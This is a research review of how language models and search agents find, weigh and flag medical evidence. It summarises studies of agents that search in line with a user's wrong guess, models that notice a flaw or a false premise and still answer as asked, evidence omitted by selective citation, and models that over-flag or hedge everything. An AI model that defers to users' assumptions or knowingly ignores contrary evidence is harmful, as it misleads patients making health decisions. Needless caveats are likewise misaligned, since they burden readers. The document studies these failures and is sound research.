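Both services mentioned the controversy for every diagnosis when the query was just its name, so they were able to find it. They often left it out when the question assumed the condition exists, as a question about its symptoms does.

The overlap figure is the number of pages that both answers cite divided by the number of different pages cited in total. If each answer cited ten pages, 0.16 would mean about three in common and 0.31 about five. Even when the two answers cited the same page, they drew on different parts of it. A service asked why a double mastectomy is dangerous, and then why it is safe, might cite the same balanced page both times but use only the facts that suited each question.

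Cutting a fact from its context can also hide whom it applies to. One answer to the query "should i get double mastectomy" was that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. The cited page included this, but the answer left out the page's explanation that the operation prevents no more cancer than less invasive surgery does, except in high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. A reader without such a mutation needed that explanation much more than other patients' reasons.

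The drop from 100% to 56% is good evidence that wording matters, although it comes from only 13 diagnoses. The overlap figures are harder to interpret because two neutral wordings of one question might also return different pages. The services date from around the start of 2025 and have changed since, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

One objection is that a service should return what people ask for. Someone who searches for complications may already know the benefits, and extra material clutters the answer. Wong and colleagues reply that confirmation bias is common in health searches, that being well informed doesn't fully prevent it, and that researchers and clinicians have their own specialist tools. The objection seems reasonable as a case for leaving out benefits, but weak as a case for leaving out complication rates. Without the rates, even a patient who knows the benefits can't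 tell a common complication from an extremely rare one.

### What an agent finds, opens and uses

Comparing finished answers doesn't show at which stage the missing evidence was lost. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, could trace this because they wrote every document themselves. They built fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, some supporting the right answer to a question and some a wrong one, and logged what ten models searched for and opened. In some runs, the user offered a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it. The table gives the fall, in percentage points, compared with runs without a guess.

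| Model | Correct answers | Runs where the search returned counter-evidence | Runs where the agent opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No detectable fall | No detectable fall | No detectable fall |

GPT-5.6 Luna tended to search for the name in the user's guess, so it got pages that supported the guess. The search tool matched keywords, so the model may have just been repeating the user's words rather than showing a preference for agreeing. Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its results but often didn't open it. GLM-5 opened it nearly as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 were as unaffected as Opus 5.

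However, the order of the results did affect Opus 5. When Xiao and Yu swapped two documents so that the one supporting the wrong answer came first, Opus 5 gave that answer 26 percentage points more often. Across the nine models with a detectable effect, the increase ranged from 7.6 to 66 points. When the models received all the relevant evidence in full and didn't have to search, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. With the misleading document first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs in which it opened a document supporting the right answer, and in 43% of the 142 runs in which it didn't. Opus 5's errors therefore seem to come mostly from which documents it chose to read.

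The agents had only three tool calls in the order test, and most documents were under 20 words long, so the effects may be smaller when an agent can read more widely. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23.0 points and GLM-5's by 30.1, although GLM-5 opened hardly any more counter-evidence. MiniMax M2.5 opened more of it but became 10.5 points less accurate.

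### Estimating what the whole pool supports

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) audits deep research agents and addresses the problem in the ten-study example, which is how to estimate the average of the whole pool from the few documents an agent opened. It fixes the candidate pool for each question in advance and scores every document between −1 and +1. The pool's average is the target, and the average of the documents the agent read is the uncorrected estimate.

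Their correction works like the weighting of an opinion poll. If a pollster is three times as likely to reach pensioners as students, each student's answer has to count three times as much. The steps are:

1. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool. The average prediction is the starting estimate.
2. In each round of the search, the system logs the probability *p* that the agent picks a given document, and the probability *s* that the search gets as far as this round.
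3. When the agent opens a document, the auditor subtracts the predicted score *m* from the actual score *Y*.
4. The auditor divides this error by *N* × *p* × *s*, where *N* is the number of documents in the pool. Documents that the agent was unlikely to pick, or unlikely to reach before stopping, therefore count for more.
5. The auditor adds up the weighted errors, divides by *K*, the maximum number of rounds, and adds the result to the starting estimate.

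```
estimate = average of m + (1/K) × Σ (Y − m) / (N × p × s)
```

Suppose that in the ten-study example the ranking gives the agent a 75% chance of opening a favourable study in each round. Each of the four favourable studies then has a probability of 0.1875, and each of the six unfavourable ones about 0.042. To keep the sum simple, let every prediction be 0, let the agent always complete four rounds, and allow it to pick the same study twice. A favourable study gets a weight of 1 / (10 × 0.1875) = 0.53, and an unfavourable one gets 2.4. For three favourable studies and one unfavourable one, the estimate is

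(3 × 0.53 − 1 × 2.4) / 4 = −0.2.

This estimate matches the pool exactly because the agent happened to open the mix of studies expected from the probabilities. If it had opened four favourable studies, the estimate would have been +0.53, and with two favourable and two unfavourable it would have been −0.93. The estimates average −0.2 over many searches, but a single one can be far off. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply only part of the correction, about 55% in their main test, and limit the result to between −1 and +1. This makes the estimate steadier, but it is no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

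### How far document order moved the evidence

The main test used 200 medical questions, with 3,169 candidate studies in total. The questions came from MS2, a dataset built from systematic reviews. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds under three orderings of the same studies: the original order, supporting studies first, and opposing studies first.

| Estimate | Average error | Shift when the order is reversed |
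|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 |
| Partial correction | 0.158 | 0.148 |

Reversing the order moved the average of the documents read by 0.245, though the available evidence was identical. A shift that large would be enough to make the −0.2 in the ten-study example slightly positive. The orderings were deliberately extreme, and ordinary search engines don't sort studies by their conclusions. In a separate analysis of another 200 MS2 questions in the same paper, the shifts were only about 0.04, so the size of the effect is uncertain even within this dataset.

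The full correction did slightly worse than no correction, as one would expect when each search reads only four documents. The partial correction reduced the average error by 9.2% and the shift by 39.4%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 non-medical debate claims. They replaced its search tool with one that recorded the selection probabilities, and ran 216 searches. The mean of the first two documents the agent read was off by 0.573 on average, and it fell into the wrong category (favourable, neutral or unfavourable) in 49% of cases. The correction cut the average error by 60.1%, to 0.229, and lowered the share of wrong categories to 31%. It also reduced the shift between orderings from 0.585 to 0.075.

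Most of the gain in accuracy came from the predictions. Used alone, without anything from the documents the agent read, they had an average error of 0.240, 58% lower than the uncorrected error. The logged probabilities added little after two documents but helped more after four.

Runs of the public agent also provide evidence that what it reads early affects what it searches for later. Each pair of runs began with the same query and differed only in the order of the documents. By the fourth search, the agent had written different queries in 64% of the pairs and opened a different sequence of documents in 75%.

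A correction that works gives the same estimate for both orderings, even if the agent read mostly favourable studies in one run and mostly unfavourable ones in the other. This removes the effect of order, so measuring that effect takes an experiment. In another 4,800 runs, Xiao and colleagues compared the agent's choice of documents with random choice, and its decision to stop with a fixed ten rounds. When they repeated a question, the effect of the agent's choice of documents was fairly consistent (a reliability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect), but the effect of its decision to stop was not (about 0.10).

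### Studies the agent could never open

The correction assumes that the agent had some chance of opening every document. If some are out of reach, no weighting can recover them, and the audit gives an interval instead of a single number. Let ρ be the share of the pool that the agent can't reach:

```
lower end = (1 − ρ) × average of reachable documents − ρ
upper end = (1 − ρ) × average of reachable documents + ρ
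```

The lower end of the interval assumes that every unreachable study scores −1, and the upper end that every one scores +1. If two of the six unfavourable studies are behind a paywall, the other eight average 0 and ρ is 0.2, so the interval runs from −0.2 to +0.2, with the true value at the lower end. In a simulation where the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, the interval contained the true value all 16,000 times, but such an interval covers about 96% of the possible range, so it does almost nothing to narrow down the true value.

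### Limits of the audit

The open web has no fixed pool of documents, so an auditor has to decide which ones to include, and unpublished studies will still be missing. A register of trials could help, because the number of missing trials would give a value for ρ.

The audit also gives every document equal weight. If three of the six unfavourable papers report the same trial, the example has only eight trials, and their average score is 0 rather than −0.2. In MS2, a document's score is the probability that it reports a significant increase in the outcome minus the probability that it reports a significant decrease. A trial like ACCORD, with a non-significant main result, would score close to 0 regardless of its size or how large a benefit its data left possible. Xiao and colleagues note that an auditor could set other weights in advance, for quality or to remove duplicates. It would make sense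 to also weight studies by how well they fit the person asking, since a pool can be representative of the literature and still contain few studies of people with diabetes.

The correction also needs the agent's logs. A company could record selection probabilities in its own product, but a user with only the finished answer can't reconstruct them. The audit covers what the agent read, so it would miss selective citation by an agent that read all ten studies but cited three.

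Simple counts would already help, and a model could report them itself:

> My search found ten trials of this treatment, and I've read four. Three of those found a benefit and one didn't. The other six could reverse that result, so I wouldn't rely on it until one of us has checked them.

### Whether a second model notices the gap

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models as judges of research agents' work, using pairs of texts that were identical except for one planted flaw. A judge scored each text separately and passed if it gave the original a higher score. Ties counted as failures, as in ForceBench. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, passed on 47.5% of 200 pairs of reports.

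Some of the flaws were omissions in the agent's working notes. In one case, an agent had found that a more stimulating environment reduced signs of inflammation in the brains of mice. The altered notes dropped those findings and went straight to what was still unknown. Omitted and invented evidence together made up 71 pairs. The best judge on these pairs, GPT-OSS-120B, had a pass rate of 38.0%.

Judges did better when they assessed one part of a text at a time. On the reports, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. But in the reports, "evidence omission" meant a claim without enough supporting detail, not a missing study that contradicted the claim. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a judge would detect that ACCORD is missing.

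A judge that only reads the answer could detect this only if it already had information about ACCORD, so a more reliable checker has to run its own search. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) checks research reports against the wider literature rather than just their citations. It counts a sentence as supported only if some source backs it and no equally credible source contradicts it. Its list of errors includes citing one trial while ignoring a larger meta-analysis that contradicts it.

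In one example from Huang and colleagues, a report stated that some researchers had proposed training dedicated models to score long texts. The paper it cited did describe earlier work that way, but an expert who looked up the earlier work found that its researchers had trained no such model. Huang and colleagues' verifier, which runs its own searches, marked the sentence as supported based on the cited paper's account.

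The researchers found that 27.0% of the test sentences they had not deliberately altered were unsupported. This is not a rate of omission, because it covers every kind of error, including invented sources and wrong numbers, and the researchers had favoured important and risky claims when choosing sentences. People also find this kind of checking hard. Specialists working alone in their own fields correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers, and 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing verifiers' arguments.

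With GPT-4.1, the verifier was right 83.4% of the time, compared with at most 58.5% for older fact-checkers that match claims to short excerpts. It cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking claims in groups of five cut the cost to $0.30 per claim but lowered accuracy to 77.9%.

Even this stricter check works one sentence at a time. "SPRINT found 25% fewer major cardiovascular events with the lower target" would pass, since no credible source disputes that SPRINT found this. ACCORD becomes relevant only if the answer also claims that the lower target helps people with diabetes, but a reader with diabetes may draw that conclusion even if the answer doesn't state it. The verifier also has to find the contrary study itself, and Huang and colleagues report that it sometimes misses critical evidence because its search is incomplete.

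## Recognising a problem and acting on it

Finding a problem with the evidence helps the reader only if it changes the answer. In the cancer experiment, GPT-4o-mini could usually identify resistance to a drug but often endorsed the drug anyway.

*CausalT5k* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, gave five models 1,000 problems with a known flaw, such as a hidden common cause. The models detected the flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they detected it and then ignored it in their final answer. Llama 3.3 70B detected the most flaws (91.2%) and still ignored what it had found in 49.5% of cases.

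A model that lacks information needs a different remedy from one that has it and doesn't use it. Some failures are plainly due to missing knowledge. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile articles that journals had withdrawn. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models said the article had not been retracted. Telling a model to be careful won't fix this, but letting it check online might. If the model already has the information, a lookup adds nothing, and a developer has to change the instructions, the order of the steps or the training.

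### Two papers from one trial

A clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report followed by analyses of subgroups, side effects or longer follow-up. ACCORD's 2010 report and later follow-up, for example, cover the same participants. A reader who counts papers instead of trials will mistake a second report on the same patients for independent confirmation.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether five models make this mistake. They built 14 "clinical families", each with one fixed medical claim, some initial evidence for it and several possible additions to that evidence. In one family, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces migraines more than placebo does in adults with episodic migraine. The initial evidence is the main report of the STRIVE trial. The possible additions include a later analysis of STRIVE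 and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

The models did the two tasks in separate calls, with no memory of one task during the other. In the recognition task, a model saw both additions side by side and picked the one that added independent evidence. It did this ten times, five with each addition listed first. In the aggregation task, it saw the initial evidence with only one addition and judged how well all the evidence together supported the claim. Its answer included a flag for independent corroboration. It did this task five times for each addition.

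In each of the three original families that tested this, GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in 10 of 10 calls, then flagged the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in 5 of 5 calls.

| Model | Families where it picked the independent trial every time | Of those with usable answers, families where it counted the second paper as independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
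| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 3 | Not applicable |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 3 | Not applicable |

Gemma and Llama each got 5 of 10 recognition calls right in every family, the score a model would get by always choosing the same letter.

GPT-5.5 discounted exact copies. In all 45 calls where the added passage was identical to one it already had, or where there was no new evidence, it reported this. It made mistakes only when new text described a trial it had already counted. The overall verdict could still be right in those cases, since one good trial may be enough to support a claim, but a reader would wrongly think that two trials agreed.

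### Why GPT-5.5 set the olaparib trial aside

GPT-5.5 did much better with evidence about the wrong patients. Three families included an added positive result from outside the claim's scope, and the model ignored it in all 15 calls.

One of these families concerns the ovarian cancer drug olaparib. The claim is about first-line maintenance, in which patients take the drug to keep their cancer under control after it has responded to their first platinum chemotherapy. The out-of-scope passage reports that olaparib delayed progression in patients whose cancer had already relapsed. The drug, the disease and the direction of the result all match the claim, so a careless reader would count the passage as further support. GPT-5.5 marked it as out of scope in all 5 calls. In three more families, the added evidence went against the claim, such as a trial in which a large yearly dose of vitamin D increased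 falls. GPT-5.5 registered the conflict in all 15 calls.

This result is encouraging, but the prompt helped. It included instructions to assess the claim as written, and it defined "out of scope" and "conflicts" as labels for each passage. It didn't mention that two papers can come from one trial, whereas the recognition prompt did, and also stated that a follow-up report or subgroup analysis of the same study is not independent. GPT-5.5 therefore handled the problems named in its instructions but, except for exact copies, missed when papers came from the same trial. As with the earlier tests of fit, it is unclear whether the model would check scope unprompted.

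Krishna and colleagues also tried supplying the missing rule. In the kidney disease family, they told the models that reports from the same trial can add detail but not independent corroboration. GPT-5.5's errors fell from 5 of 5 calls to 0 of 5, although the rule did not identify which papers shared a trial. In two later families, they showed the models the trial identifiers and told them to group reports by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 of 5 calls to 0 of 5 in each family, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Qwen3-4B made the error in every call with or without these instructions, even though it had identified the independent trial perfectly in all three families.

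The number of families is small. Repeating a call five times shows how consistent a model is on one case, not how many cases it gets wrong. A model that made this mistake in half of all such cases would have a one in eight chance of making it in all three original families. GPT-5.5 also made it in most calls in three other families, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the researchers selected the families rather than sampling them from the medical literature.

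Rejected answers weaken the comparison between models. The software rejected any answer that broke the required format or misquoted a passage. It accepted all 550 of GPT-5.5's answers but rejected 70 of Qwen's and between 140 and 155 from each of the other three models. These rejections left some families with no result.

Because the calls were separate, the experiment also can't show that GPT-5.5 noticed the shared trial and ignored it. Presenting the two papers side by side and asking whether they are independent is a strong hint. GPT-5.5 could recognise the shared trial when asked, but it may never have noticed it during the aggregation task.

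### Reading evidence strength from internal activity

Some researchers look for unused knowledge inside the model instead of asking it a second question. When a model processes a text, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, then check whether the probe predicts the labels of new examples. If it does, the numbers contain information about the label.

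Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, applied this method to 22 open-weight models and 20,611 medical claims, each graded for the strength of its evidence on the same four levels as GRADE. The study measured the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often a probe gives a claim with a certain grade a higher score for that grade than a claim without it. Chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%. Averaged over the four grades, the median model's probe reached 71.8%.

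When the models had to state the grade in words, their median accuracy was 22.2%, slightly worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. Giving them eight worked examples didn't help (21.8%).

The probes were about 47% accurate, slightly worse than always answering "low", which would have been right for 48.5% of the test claims (1,501 of 3,093). Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it measures whether stronger evidence gets a higher grade. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect ordering, the probes scored 0.34 and the stated grades scored −0.03.

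The study's control for wording makes it unlikely that the models encode the strength of the evidence internally but leave it out of their answers. A classifier that only counted words and strings of letters, with no language model involved, reached an AUROC of 78.9%. Adding the models' internal activity to it improved the result for none of the 22 models. The probes were probably picking up vocabulary that is more common in claims with a particular grade. Probes trained on two of the study's three grading systems also failed to transfer to the third, where they scored 52.0%, which is close to chance.

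There are two further reasons for caution. First, the probes learned from 14,425 graded claims, whereas the models were given at most eight before stating their own grades, so part of the gap reflects practice with the labels. Second, 96% of the graded claims come from a database that automatically scores single trials for risk of bias. The models were given a short statement of each trial's findings, and a clinician might not be able to grade the trial from that either. Tayebi Arasteh had no human raters to compare with the models. The results are a good reason not to trust the grades these models state, but weak evidence that the models contain information their stated grades don't reflect.

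Even a probe that passes the wording control shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected corrupted text in the input almost perfectly, yet its reading didn't predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing its internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes. Tayebi Arasteh pushed six models' activity along the direction associated with stronger evidence, and this shifted their stated certainty no more reliably than a push in a random direction did.

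*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a much larger gap, using medical cases that physicians wrote and judged. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model flagged only 45.1% of the hazards in its written answers. The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but this isn't meaningful because AUROC is not a detection rate. The gap is probably still real, because a probe with an AUROC that high could catch most of the hazards with few false alarms.

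### Correcting a question and answering it anyway

In the clearest cases, a model points out a problem but disregards it in the same answer. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, collected 1,103 health questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians reply. Each time, the clinician had rejected an assumption in the question instead of answering it as asked. In an invented but typical example, someone with a small bump under their armpit asks for the best treatments for lymphoma, and the clinician replies that lymphoma is rare and that the bump looks more like a harmless skin irritation.

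The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models. GPT-5 used conditions written by physicians to judge whether each answer corrected a false assumption and whether it still provided what the question asked for. Its judgements matched those of physicians 93% of the time on a sample. In a second version of the test, the models also received a list of the false assumptions, taken from the clinician's reply.

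| Model | Corrects a false assumption | Still answers as asked | Still answers as asked, given the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

GPT-5 corrected an assumption in 88 of the 100 answers and answered as asked in 73, so it must have done both in at least 61.

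In the last column, the models no longer had to recognise the false assumptions themselves. All five corrected at least one assumption in 92% to 100% of answers, but they still answered between a third and three fifths of the questions as asked. Asking the models to identify the assumptions before answering made almost no difference for GPT-5 (73% to 72%), though it helped Llama (74% to 52%).

This standard is strict. In another example, a 67-year-old who takes insulin has a red toe and asks how to remove a splinter. GPT-5 warned that people with diabetes can develop infections quickly and said not to try if the toe was swollen or warm, then gave instructions. Any description of splinter removal counted as a failure, even alongside advice to go to an emergency department. Instructions arguably make removal safer for people who will try it anyway, but this defence is weaker when the warning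 is easy to miss. Physicians reviewed ten GPT-5 answers that corrected an assumption, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

MedRedFlag contains only questions that needed redirecting, so it can't show how often models reject a sound premise. It also tests how models handle false assumptions in questions, not whether they notice that a cited study doesn't apply. But an answer about blood pressure could fail in the same way if it mentioned in one sentence that SPRINT excluded people with diabetes, then spent ten paragraphs on how to get below 120. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) describes this pattern in models that answer from retrieved documents. Some answers noted that the evidence conflicted but still gave the dangerous recommendation.

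### Trials of hammers and poisons

Supplied documents can also stop a model from using what it knows. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions from MedEvidence, the set built from Cochrane reviews, along with the trial reports needed to answer them. They created 809 altered items by replacing the treatment throughout with a made-up word, a treatment for another condition, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the "treatment", or choose "uncertain".

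In one altered trial about children with ear infections, 7% of those given "hammer" were still in pain after 48 hours, compared with 25% of those given a placebo. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model, concluded that the hammer was clearly superior. It also accepted a double-blind trial in which each patient received a liver transplant and a sham procedure in turn, and in which the benefit of the transplant wore off soon after treatment stopped.

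Adding the altered trial reports made most models more willing to commit to an answer:

- When the prompt told the models to be sceptical and question whether claims were plausible, they chose "uncertain" somewhat more often for the altered items than for the originals, but the average increase was below 13 percentage points for every model.
- With trial reports in the input, up to 80% of answers about poisons showed no awareness that anything was wrong.
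- A check of 1,600 sampled answers found no refusals.

The models had some of the relevant knowledge. Without the trial reports, often more than 80% of answers about everyday objects showed some sign that the object was out of place, but this share dropped sharply when the reports were included. Mo and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B to tell objects from treatments. In a case study of one word in this one model, the probe classified "toaster" as an object at first, but as a treatment after about six mentions in an altered trial. Inserting the word into random sentences from other trials did not have this effect.

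In a further test, another model checked the evidence for false or dangerous content and passed its warnings to two small models. The small models' reasoning showed more awareness of the problem, and they became slightly more uncertain, but they still mostly followed the evidence.

How serious this behaviour is depends on what the models were asked to do. They had to answer from the articles, and "higher" accurately reports the result in the altered articles. Qwen2.5-7B wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)", correctly guessing the original drug, and an odd word in an otherwise coherent report might well be a code name or an editing error. None of the four options meant "this can't be right", and the prompt defined "uncertain" as a matter of weak or missing evidence. But the models also had to give a rationale, and few used it to point out the problem. Letting them answer in their own words did not solve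 the problem either. Mo and colleagues claim only that current models seem to have no point at which they stop relying on the text, not that they know how a model should respond to every such case.

### What could explain the gap

The way the task is posed has the best experimental support as an explanation for why models don't act on problems they can recognise. A model asked how well some passages support a claim may not check whether they come from the same trial. When Krishna and colleagues changed the instructions but not the evidence, GPT-5.5 stopped making this error. Having a model name the kind of conflict before it answers also changes the task, although the size of that gain is disputed. But instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B kept making the error after it was given the rule, and GPT-5 answered 60% of the MedRedFlag questions as asked even when the false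 assumptions were listed for it.

Deference to supplied text explains the counterfactual trial results well, because the same models showed more doubt about the same substitutions when they were given no trial reports. It explains the other results less well, since GPT-5.5 readily set aside the olaparib passage and the main MedRedFlag test supplied only a patient's question, with no documents. Widening the explanation to include deference to the user's assumptions would make it hard to distinguish from the third explanation.

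That explanation is how the models were trained. Sambara and colleagues suggest that developers train models to treat helpfulness as answering the question asked, with rewards that often depend on the person who asked it. A model trained this way would learn to avoid corrections because they cause friction, or to add the correction and then answer anyway. This is plausible and matches what GPT-5 did with the splinter, but none of these experiments tests it, because none varied how the models were trained.

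The closest evidence comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models real experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of about 75% and 74%. But their stated probabilities were on average no closer to the truth than answering 50% every time. Telling models to start from 50% made the probabilities somewhat more realistic but worsened the ranking. Training a smaller open model with a reward for accurate probabilities improved both.

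Igoe and colleagues then trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its probabilities remained realistic in the new area, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not carry over. This suggests that stating a realistic level of doubt is partly a general skill that a model can learn once, while it has to learn which evidence matters separately in each field. The general skill may have transferred because exactly half of the hypotheses were true in every area. The experiment shows that training can change this behaviour, but it does not show that earlier training caused the problem.

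It isn't clear that more capable models have a smaller gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested 14 models on medical advice that had been revised. All of them recognised the revision more often than they fully incorporated it into their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, had a gap of 20.1 percentage points. It incorporated the new knowledge more often than GPT-5.6 Luna, but the difference between their gaps could easily be due to chance.

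The existing experiments can therefore distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it, and they can show when an instruction is enough to fix that failure. They can't separate deference from training, because training may be what makes models defer. To do that, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, rewarding one for answering directly and the other for acting on flaws in the evidence, and then give both the same tests.

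## Methods for getting models to flag, and the cost of flagging too much

A method that makes a model flag more often isn't necessarily an improvement, because needless flags have a cost too. A flag is worth including when

```
p × H > C
```

Here p is the chance that the difference would change the reader's decision, H is the harm they would avoid by changing it, and C is the burden of the caveat, mostly the reader's time and attention. If H is 100 times C, as it easily could be with a cancer drug, a 1% chance justifies a flag. If H is only five times C, as with a choice between two similar moisturisers, the chance has to exceed 20%. C also rises with every caveat already in the answer, so a model that finds several differences should start with the one with the largest p × H.

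### Scoring flags

Suppose 20 of 100 answers cite a study with a material misfit, meaning one that passes this test. An eager model flags 18 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80. A selective model flags 14 of the 20 and 8 of the other 80.

| | Eager model | Selective model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of misfits flagged) | 90% | 70% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 31% | 64% |
| Answers handled correctly, out of 100 | 58 | 86 |

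The eager model looks excellent if judged by recall alone, but more than two thirds of its flags are unnecessary. Counting correct answers is no better, because a model that never flagged anything would get 80 right and beat the eager model.

The eager model raises 36 more flags than the selective one and catches 4 more misfits, or one for every nine extra flags. It is therefore preferable only if H is more than nine times C.

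Precision also depends on how common misfits are. With no change in its behaviour, the eager model would have a precision of 64% if half the answers in a test had a misfit, but about 9% if only 5 in 100 did. A benchmark with an unusually large share of misfits will therefore make over-flagging look less harmful than it would be in ordinary use.

Models' existing hedges are a poor substitute for flags. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging barely distinguished the two (an AUROC of 56%, where 50% is chance). When questions left out information the models needed, such as what the question referred to, only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the gap, though the text search used to count them may have missed unusual phrasings.

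### A matched test

The diabetes and left-handedness test described earlier can measure both kinds of error at once. It pairs two versions of a question, one mentioning a relevant fact and the other an irrelevant one, and a model passes the pair only if it flags the first and not the second. A model that always flags or never flags passes no pairs. If each model's errors on the two versions are independent, the eager model passes 45% of pairs (0.9 × 0.5) and the selective model passes 63% (0.7 × 0.9).

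The irrelevant facts need careful design. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses a suitable method, adding one phrase to an emergency case, such as that the patient needs an interpreter or has no insurance, and leaving the symptoms, vital signs and examination findings unchanged. Irrelevant details can affect a model's answer. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), removing details about skin and rashes from hernia cases could shift a model's diagnosis away from skin and allergic conditions and back towards the hernia.

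The closest large test is *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which changed facts about a patient so that a drug-safety rule started or stopped applying. Under one rule, doctors should reduce the dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres a minute. One question describes a 73-year-old man with a clearance of 52 and asks which painkillers need a lower dose because of his kidneys, and the correct answer is none.

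| Model | Correct when the warning applies | Correct when it no longer applies | Both questions in a linked pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Average of 28 models | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

Most models were better at giving a warning than at withdrawing it when the facts changed, which is a form of over-flagging. When models got a withdrawal question wrong, 85.6% of their responses mentioned the changed fact, and 69.8% still selected the same drugs as before. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, wrote that "none of the above" was correct for the man on tramadol, then cited the general risk with weak kidneys and chose tramadol anyway. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, did much better than Gemma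 at both giving and withdrawing warnings, but still got about two thirds of the withdrawal questions wrong.

Part of the imbalance may come from the format, since the right answer to a withdrawal question is often "none of the above", and models may avoid that option for other reasons. The test also includes only changes that affect the answer, so it can't detect a model that reacts to irrelevant details such as left-handedness.

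### Prompts that name the check

General instructions to be accurate have worked poorly. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of their summaries broader. By contrast, asking the ForceBench judges whether a passage supported a claim at its full strength roughly halved their errors.

The second instruction most likely helps because it changes the task. A model can check a hazard ratio for accuracy by comparing it with the trial report, and stop once the two match. To say whether the trial included people like the user, it must look up who took part and compare them with the user. Longer instructions alone don't explain the gain, because a list of irrelevant criteria didn't help the ForceBench judges.

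The instruction from Krishna and colleagues to group reports by trial identifier, which stopped GPT-5.5 from double-counting trials, also tells the model what to check. It worked for Ministral-3-8B too in the one family where that model gave usable answers (from 5 errors in 5 calls to none), but it helped Gemma-3-4B no more than it had helped Qwen3-4B. Rewording the prompt without naming the check seems to do little. GPT-5.5 made the error in 16 of 20 calls across the original prompt and a version with its instructions reordered. Since trials usually have registration numbers, a developer can have ordinary software supply the identifiers rather than relying on the model to infer them.

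Instructing a model to hedge everything doesn't tell it what to check, and can make its answers worse. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) told two models to avoid definite claims and use words such as "may" or "might", as a company's lawyers might require. The instruction didn't limit length or depth, yet the models' scores fell by 26.4% and 26.8%. Hedging everything also removes the distinction between "reduces" and "may reduce" that GRADE's standard wording depends on.

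A prompt for applicability could read:

> For each study you cite, work out who took part and how the user differs from them. Mention a difference only if it could change the user's decision, and explain what they should do about it.

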